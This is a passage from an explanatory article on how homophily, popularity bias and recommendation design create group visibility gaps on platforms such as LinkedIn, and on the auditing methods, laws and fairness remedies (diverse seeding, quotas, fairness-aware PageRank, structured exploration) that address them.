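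Platforms can give outside auditors better access to their data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a project in which LinkedIn let auditors analyze 70 million feed ranking events without seeing individual records. The auditors sent questions to LinkedIn, whose computers returned totals with random noise added to protect privacy. The auditors compared industries, but a similar arrangement could be used to compare men's and women's reach.

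Even a company with full access cannot answer the question with an ordinary A/B test, which gives random halves of the users different versions of the feed. Each author has readers in both halves, so both versions affect every author's reach. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues at LinkedIn explain in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* that this makes effects on authors harder to measure than effects on readers.

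### Which test detects what?

Different tests detect different sources of a gap:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Change only a hidden gender setting | Whether the platform uses the setting | Learned signals, audience preferences and earlier growth |
| Change only the visible name or photo | How the platform and audience together respond to apparent gender | Differences in topic, style and earlier growth |
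| Match accounts by followers and activity | A gap between accounts that are otherwise similar | Whatever made followers or activity unequal |
| Simulate the network without homophily | How much of the gap homophily could explain | Any cause missing from the model |
| Report shares at every popularity level | Where the gap is and whether it changes direction | The cause of the gap |

A test that changes a label works best when researchers assign the label at random and repeat the test many times. Economists have long sent employers identical résumés under different names to test for discrimination. Online, researchers could use new accounts that start from the same position, but these have few followers, so the results may not apply to the most visible users.

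A simulation can estimate the effect of homophily in a whole network. In the earlier example from Avin and colleagues' model, with a minority of 30 percent and ρ = 0.7, the minority makes up 15 percent of nodes with at least 100 links. Without homophily, it would make up 30 percent. If the share in a real network were 10 percent, homophily could account for 15 of the 20 missing percentage points, and the other 5 would need another explanation. But researchers estimate homophily from existing links, which the platform's recommendations may have influenced, so users' own preferences may not explain all 15 points.

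The Twitter study of perceived gender by Nilizadeh and colleagues shows the strengths and limits of comparing similar accounts. The researchers counted a first name as male or female only if it belongs to that gender at least 95 percent of the time, and human coders agreed with this method in 81.5 percent of a sample. They then used regression to estimate the difference between men and women whose accounts were otherwise alike. They allowed for the number of accounts each user followed, because people often follow back, and for verified status, as a rough measure of fame outside Twitter.

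They also adjusted for topic, because homophily can benefit men even when users have no preference for following men. If a large community interested in politics is mostly male, and its members follow others who share that interest, men will gain more followers because of the community's size. The adjustment made little difference to the results. But only about 3 percent of the accounts had a topic label, so it was a weak test of homophily for the rest.

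Adjusting for the number of followers, as Nilizadeh and colleagues did when they compared retweets, can hide part of the gap between men and women. Suppose men have twice as many followers as women and each follower produces the same number of retweets. Men then get twice as many retweets, but men and women with the same number of followers get equally many. The adjusted comparison is right for testing whether followers treat men and women differently, but not for measuring how unequal visibility is overall.

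The study found a large gap in followers only in the top quarter of accounts, and the division into quarters may be part of the reason. Accounts within each lower quarter have fairly similar numbers of followers, which limits the gap that can appear there, while the top quarter has no upper limit. Reporting women's share at each number of followers would avoid this problem.

### Who is responsible for a systemic gap?

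Calling a gap systemic describes how it arose but does not settle who should address it. Hinchliffe accepts that LinkedIn probably does not use gender, but points out that if the feed relies on position and network, men would still have an advantage because they have one in business generally. AFP quotes a user, Frithiofsson, who also doubts that LinkedIn is programmed to promote women less, but believes that bias can emerge from data, feedback loops and ideas about what sounds professional.

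A platform can object that it should not be held responsible for its users' tastes or for inequality that began elsewhere. Goldman, in *Court Doesn’t Expect YouTube to Moderate Content Perfectly*, adds that no agreed standard exists for unbiased moderation. Large platforms inevitably make millions of mistakes, and with enough data, almost any group could find a statistical difference to complain about. He therefore thinks creators should need direct evidence of discrimination to win in court.

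This is a strong argument against inferring intent from a gap, but a weaker one against measuring the gap and trying to reduce it. Platforms choose which signals to use and can compare the results of different designs. If a company measures how much its design adds to a gap and leaves the design unchanged, it can no longer call that effect accidental. In the earlier example of two groups gaining followers, users produced the original difference in popularity, but recommendations that favored large accounts then reduced one group's share of new followers from 50 to 48.7 percent.

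A US court has considered a similar argument about customers' ratings of drivers in an app. According to Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022), the court could imagine discrimination if the company fired drivers for poor ratings or knew that the ratings were biased. The court dismissed the case but allowed the plaintiff to try again, because the complaint cited no specific research showing unequal treatment of minority drivers. A company can therefore face legal trouble for acting on its users' bias, at least in employment.

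### What does the law cover?

US civil rights law covers little of the inequality described here. Section 1981 requires proof of intent and applies to race, not sex. The federal law on public accommodations, such as hotels and restaurants, does not cover sex either. California's Unruh Act does, but it generally requires proof of intent too. Disparate-impact claims are possible mainly in employment and housing, so they are more relevant to job advertisements or recruiters' searches than to the reach of ordinary posts. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such claims low priority, although private lawsuits remain possible.

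A rule that names a group may still be legal if the law does not protect that group. Federal law prohibits many kinds of discrimination against disabled people, but generally not discrimination based on poverty or unattractiveness, two of the grounds in TikTok's documents. Platforms can also invoke Section 230 and freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

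The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn, to assess every year whether their services create systemic risks. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, and the assessment must consider how recommendation systems are designed. Platforms must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks they find, and they must pay for independent audits. Approved researchers can request access to data, which could allow the kind of study that LinkedIn's critics wanted.

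"Systemic" has a broader meaning in this law than in network research. It covers risks to society from a service's design, operation or use, including both deliberate policies and unintended effects. The duties apply without proof that the platform meant to disadvantage a group, so they can cover all four sources of a visibility gap. Platforms must look for harmful effects and respond to them, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so. The law does not guarantee individual users equal reach or require each group to have a proportional share of the top ranks.

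## Which selection rules and remedies narrow the gap?

Several remedies can narrow a visibility gap between groups, but one designed for the most popular accounts can fail to narrow the gap among less popular ones, or overcorrect it. Most remedies require a platform to know who belongs to which group, and few are supported by evidence from a live platform. The simplest step is to reconsider the popularity cut-off, because selecting only popular items also changes the balance between groups.

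### Where to set the cut-off

An employer who advertises a job in chat groups might post only in groups above a certain size. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with the QQ data, in which women's share rises with group size up to 55 members and then falls. The audience had more than the usual share of women when the minimum size was 63 members or lower, and more than the usual share of men when it was higher.

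The simulation assumes that every member of a chosen group sees the advert, and it counts viewers, not applicants. It also leaves out groups with more than 100 members. If women are even scarcer in those groups, including them would lower the group size at which the advantage reverses.

The following invented figures show how the direction can change. For simplicity, each group's members all belong to the same side.

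| Members per group | Groups | Minority's groups | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 50 | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| All sizes | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The minority has 10,750 of the 35,000 members, or 30.7 percent. If an advert runs only in the largest groups, 15 percent of its audience is from the minority. If it runs in every group with at least 50 members, the minority's share is 31.7 percent, only slightly above its overall share because the largest groups are still included. An employer who wants to reach more of the minority would do better to choose only the groups with 50 members, where its share is 40 percent.

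A minimum size can favor the minority only if the minority is scarce in the smallest groups as well as the largest. In the earlier example of the chasm effect, the minority was scarce only in large groups, so any minimum size would have favored the majority.

The second simulation concerns fact-checking. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so fact-checkers depend partly on users to report false stories, and they often prioritize stories with many reports. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the number of reports from a group varies randomly around half its membership. A group of 100 would send about 50 reports and a group of 50 about 25. The simulated fact-checkers rank the stories by number of reports, break ties in favor of the larger group, and check a fixed percentage from the top.

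When fact-checkers checked only a few stories, groups that supported the ruling BJP got more than their share of the protection, but when they checked many, the opposing minority did. The table above shows the same pattern. The minority has only 15 of the 100 largest groups but 175 of the 500 largest, or 35 percent. If fact-checkers cover those 500, they reach 58 percent of the minority's groups and 46 percent of the majority's. The groups they still miss are the smallest, where the minority is less common. If they check everything, the minority's share falls to 30 percent, which is its share of all groups.

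This result depends on both sides being equally willing to report false stories. If opponents of the BJP reported twice as readily, their groups of 50 would send as many reports as the BJP's groups of 100. The simulation also treats each group's reports separately, although the same false image can spread through many groups. And it uses the WhatsApp sample, whose evidence for a chasm is weak.

### Where remedies act

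Other remedies change who gets a message first, how a site ranks accounts, how the network grows, or how new items start.

| Remedy | Main cost | Needs group labels? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse seeding | Can reduce reach in small campaigns | Yes | Simulations, some on real networks |
| Quotas and exposure rules | Can put less relevant results higher | Yes | A live test in LinkedIn's recruiter search |
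| Fairness-aware PageRank | Departs from the original ranking | Yes | Tests on stored network data |
| Growth interventions | Can suggest accounts that users want less | Usually | Models and simulations |
| Structured exploration | Uses new users' first recommendations for testing | No | Simulations, some starting from film ratings |

A rule that reserves places for women can give some of them to men if the platform has to infer gender. If 30 percent of candidates are women and the platform infers gender correctly for 90 percent of women and 90 percent of men, only 79 percent of the people it labels as women are women. Ten reserved places would then go to about eight women and two men. Using labels in a rule is also a form of disparate treatment, which can create legal risks even if the rule's purpose is to reduce inequality.

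### Choosing who hears first

To spread a message through a network, a health agency or company can first give it to a limited number of people, called seeds. A common method is to choose the best-connected people. Where homophily and rich-get-richer growth have kept minority members from becoming the best connected, this method selects few of them, and the message may hardly reach the rest of their group.

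Stoica, Han and Chaintreau (2020) compared this method with two alternatives in *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity*. According to the survey *FairSNA* (2022), parity seeding gives each group seeds in proportion to its size, while diversity seeding uses a mix of parity and the label-blind method. Both set a lower minimum number of links for minority seeds than for majority seeds, and neither needs a larger budget.

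Fairer seeding can also increase total reach because well-connected people often have contacts who have already heard the message. Suppose the next seed could be a majority member with 20 contacts or a minority member with 15. Early on, 10 percent of the majority member's contacts and 2 percent of the minority member's have heard the message, so the majority member can tell 18 new people and the minority member about 15. Later, when 80 percent and 40 percent have heard it, the majority member can tell 4 new people and the minority member 9.

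The advantage therefore depends on the size of the campaign. Stoica simulated a network of about 53,000 people with an 18.6 percent minority and strong homophily (ρ = 0.135). Diversity seeding reached more people than label-blind seeding once there were more than 9,118 seeds, and parity seeding did so above 11,286. These thresholds are 17 and 21 percent of the network, more people than most campaigns can contact directly. When the two groups were closer in size, diversity seeding needed fewer seeds to outperform label-blind seeding, but parity seeding did not.

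*FairSNA* reverses the condition, describing it as a budget *below* a threshold, which conflicts with Stoica's figures. Stoica, Han and Chaintreau also report that data from DBLP, the computer science database, often meet their condition for seeding to be both fairer and more effective. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) calls their theoretical setting "rather specific" because it assumes two unequal groups in a network that grew by biased preferential attachment.

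Smaller campaigns may still be able to treat groups fairly without losing too much reach. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019) tested algorithms on four real networks of homeless young people, which earlier researchers had used to plan HIV prevention. With only 15 seeds, the standard algorithm for maximizing reach could treat groups very unequally. Correcting this seemed to reduce reach by much less than in the theoretical worst case.

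The size of the gap depends on homophily. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (2024) reports that label-blind seeding gives groups unequal access to information when homophily is moderate, but fairly equal access when networks are very integrated or very segregated. The growth models show a similar pattern for degree.

Organizers who don't know which group each person belongs to could choose more seeds at random. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2020) proved that, for large classes of random networks, slightly more seeds chosen at random can spread a message further than the original number chosen optimally. They did not study groups, but random selection includes each group in proportion to its size on average. The message may still not reach both groups equally, because minority seeds may have fewer contacts.

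### Quotas and exposure rules

A quota reserves a minimum number of places near the top of a list. For example, a site might require at least three of its ten featured designers to belong to a minority that makes up 30 percent of all its designers. This corrects the number of places the minority gets, but its three designers could still be ranked last.

An exposure rule takes position into account. Suppose the first place gets one unit of attention, the second a half, the third a third and so on. Designers in places 8, 9 and 10 together get 11 percent of the ten places' attention. Moving them to places 2, 4 and 8 raises their share to 30 percent.

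The loss in relevance depends on how much less relevant the items that move up are than those they replace. If the fourth and fifth designers are almost equally relevant, swapping them makes little difference to readers. The loss is greater if the site has few suitable minority designers and must move someone up from far down the list. The loss is also hard to measure if relevance scores come from past clicks, which already reflect unequal visibility.

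In 2019, Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn reported on a live test of a rule of this kind in the company's search tool for recruiters, where an algorithm adjusted the gender balance of the top results. The results became more representative without a significant loss on the company's business measures, and LinkedIn adopted the algorithm. Recruiters usually look through many suitable candidates, so a similar rule could affect business measures differently in a feed of posts.

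Quotas and exposure rules do not directly change the underlying network. If the site dropped such a rule, the old ranking would return, except where promoted designers had gained followers in the meantime. In a network with rich-get-richer growth, those followers could have a lasting effect.

### Fairness-aware PageRank

PageRank gives each account a share of a total score. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, call a ranking fair if a group's members together receive a chosen fraction of this total, such as the group's share of the population. They developed two types of algorithm:

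- The first changes where the imaginary reader lands when jumping to a new account instead of following a link. If jumps lead more often to minority accounts, or to accounts that link to them, the minority's score rises. Some targets are impossible to reach in this way.
- The second makes every account divide its influence between the groups in the chosen proportions. If someone follows nine men and one woman and the target for women is 30 percent, the woman receives 30 percent of that person's influence and each man about 8 percent. Ordinary PageRank would give each of them 10 percent.

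The second approach can greatly change how much each link counts. Wang, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting*, therefore require only the final totals to be close to the target. Their algorithm adjusts the weights of existing links in many small steps and can limit how much any weight changes. A social network could do this by showing people more or fewer posts from accounts they already follow. The method adds no links, so it does not depend on users accepting new suggestions.

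On a news dataset, their main method kept the order of accounts within each group much closer to the original than earlier methods did. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order does not change, was between 0.88 and 0.998, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for earlier methods. But the method cannot reach every target share of the score. If a reader jumps to a random account 15 percent of the time, a group with 20 percent of accounts will always receive between 3 and 88 percent of the total score, however the links are weighted. The actual links usually narrow this range further.

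Wang and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which compares the totals with the target separately for readers who start in each group. The separate comparison is needed because two equally large groups that never link to each other each get half of the total score, even though readers who start in one never see the other. The stricter version changed the rankings within groups more, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 on the news data.

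Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairRARI*, take a different approach that guarantees the target. Their algorithm repeats two steps until the scores stop changing:

1. Update all scores by the ordinary PageRank rule.
2. Move the scores to the nearest set of values that meets the fairness requirements, where "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes.

This process provably always settles on a single result. In tests on 22 real datasets, it took at most 10 percent longer than ordinary PageRank, and its scores were usually closer to the original ones than those of earlier methods that met the target.

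Meeting a group target can still harm individual accounts. The simplest correction computes ordinary PageRank first and then makes the smallest possible change to the final scores. The example below uses ten accounts, four of them in the minority, and a target of 40 percent for the minority:

| | Original scores (%) | Corrected scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 | 36.25, 16.25, 6.25, 1.25, 0, 0 |
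| Minority | 10, 4, 3, 3 | 15, 9, 8, 8 |

Each minority account gains 5 points. Each majority account loses 3.75 points, or its whole score if that was lower. The most popular account therefore loses about 9 percent of its score, while the two least popular majority accounts fall to zero. The minority now has its full share of the total, but the majority still holds the top two places.

Kariotakis and Konar found the same problem in a network of political books. When they raised one group's share from 47 to 90 percent, the simple correction cut the scores of 37 of the other group's 49 books to zero. Their method cut none to zero, because it spreads the correction through the network's links. It can also guarantee chosen accounts a minimum score, which protects low-scoring accounts better than a group total alone.

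Both recent studies measure the loss of ranking quality as the distance from the original PageRank scores or order. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but it treats the original ranking as the ideal. Neither study included user ratings of whether the new rankings were more or less relevant, or tests of the algorithms on a live platform.

### Changing how the network grows

Growth interventions change who joins a network or whom its members link to. In 2023, Leonie Neuhäuser and colleagues compared the two in a network model and found that even extreme quotas for newcomers did little to improve the minority's position in the ranking unless people also changed whom they linked to.

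Avin and colleagues' model can show what such changes might achieve in the long run. As before, the minority initially makes up 30 percent of newcomers, and people turn down 30 percent of the other-group accounts they come across.

| Change | Minority's share of newcomers | Minority's share of accounts with at least 100 links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% |
| More minority newcomers | 40% | 30% |
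| Majority turns down 16% of minority accounts | 30% | 30% |
| Majority turns down no minority accounts | 30% | 49% |

A quota that raises the minority to 40 percent of newcomers doubles its share near the top, but leaves that share well below 40 percent. More links from the majority to the minority can close the gap without changing who joins. The majority can keep some of its preference for its own group, because minority members continue to favor each other. If the majority loses that preference entirely, the minority becomes over-represented near the top.

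These results are for a network that has followed the new rules for a very long time. On an existing platform, new accounts benefit first and the makeup of the most-linked accounts changes last, because older accounts keep their lead, just as formerly restricted accounts stay behind after a platform lifts its restrictions. Once the majority's rejection rate falls to 16 percent, accounts of the same age in the two groups grow at almost the same percentage rate, so the ratio of their link counts hardly changes.

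A platform can suggest minority accounts to majority users more often, but this requires group labels, and users may ignore the suggestions. Suggesting some accounts at random needs no labels and reduces the advantage of popular accounts, but users would still choose among the suggestions based on their own preferences.

### Giving new items a fair start

Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, tried to reduce the effect of early luck on new platforms by controlling the first two recommendations each user sees.

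In their model, all users agree on which creators are better, and each user follows a creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows, so a user who sees a better creator first won't follow a worse one later. The researchers balance this effect by showing every pair of creators in both orders to equal numbers of users.

With three creators, there are six ordered pairs. If the platform shows each pair to a different user, the best creator ends with four followers, the second-best with three and the worst with two. In general, with n creators and k users per ordered pair, the creator in quality rank i has k(2n − i − 1) followers after two rounds. This number falls as i rises, so the order by followers matches the order by quality. After that, the platform can use any recommendation algorithm.

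Jaoua and colleagues simulated a platform with 100 creators and 49,500 users, or five users for each ordered pair of creators. They counted a result as fair to a creator if the creator ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. With the structured start, every creator had a fair result in at least 80 percent of runs. Without it, the worst-off creators had a fair result in only 57 percent of runs with popularity-based recommendations and 58 percent with random ones. The structured start did not reduce the quality of the creators that users eventually followed.

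Real users are less consistent. According to the study's formula, if users make the right choice 90 percent of the time, about 22 users per ordered pair of creators are enough for a 95 percent chance that the better creator comes out ahead in a single comparison. If they are right 80 percent of the time, it takes 78 users per pair, so a platform with 100 creators would need about 770,000 users.

The method also has to start early. In simulations that began with historical ratings of 100 film-noir titles from the MovieLens dataset, the structured start helped only if the platform had less than about 5 percent of those ratings. With about 9 percent, low-quality films did worse than under popularity-based recommendations.

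Structured exploration reduces the influence of luck but not of homophily. Suppose two creators are equally good, but one belongs to a 20 percent minority and the other to the majority. If every user has a 60 percent chance of preferring the creator from their own group, the minority creator wins only 44 percent of the comparisons (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40). Balancing the order of the recommendations does not remove that disadvantage. The researchers have begun to study users with different tastes, but their main results assume that all users have the same preferences.

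### Does a correction for the top help lower down?

Suppose a platform applies one correction to all three sizes of chat group in the first table, and its recommendations initially match the minority's share at each size. To raise that share from 15 to 30 percent among the largest groups, it would have to give minority groups about 2.4 times their previous weight. The same increase would raise their share from 40 to 62 percent among the medium-sized groups, where they were already over-represented, and from 25 to 45 percent among the smallest.

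A quota that covers only the largest groups avoids this problem, but it does nothing directly for the minority's 125 smallest groups. Fixing the minority's share at exactly 30 percent for every group size would help its small and large groups but reduce the visibility of its medium-sized ones. Requiring *at least* 30 percent would not affect the medium-sized groups.

A platform could also set a separate target for each range of popularity. The PageRank algorithms of Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues can apply a target within a chosen set of accounts, such as women's share of the score among authors in one field. A platform could do the same for accounts with few followers, although the researchers do not propose this use. It would need enough accounts in each range to tell a real gap from chance.

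### Why less popularity bias may not help a minority

Platforms could avoid group labels by simply recommending popular items less. This would help a minority that is scarce among the most popular items, provided the attention goes to items where the minority is better represented. Suppose the largest groups in the first table receive 50 percent of recommendations, the medium-sized ones 40 percent and the smallest 10 percent. The minority then receives 26 percent of all recommendations. Three changes, each of which moves 10 percentage points of recommendations to smaller groups, have different effects:

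| Recommendations move | Minority's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| From the largest groups to the medium-sized ones | 28.5% |
| From the largest groups to the smallest ones | 27% |
| From the medium-sized groups to the smallest ones | 24.5% |

All three changes favor less popular groups, but the last one hurts the minority. If a minority is over-represented at the top, as authors from prestigious institutions are in citation networks, recommending the most popular accounts less often would also lower that minority's share.

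Evidence from live platforms does not establish how often this happens. The Netflix experiment, for example, compared titles rather than social groups. Kariotakis and Konar also caution that their results on fairness between groups do not extend to fairness between popular and unpopular accounts.

In Bachmann and colleagues' simulations, links to random friends of friends narrowed the gap between groups but usually made the network as a whole more unequal. A platform that encouraged such links could report progress on group fairness while most users in both groups fell further behind the most popular accounts.
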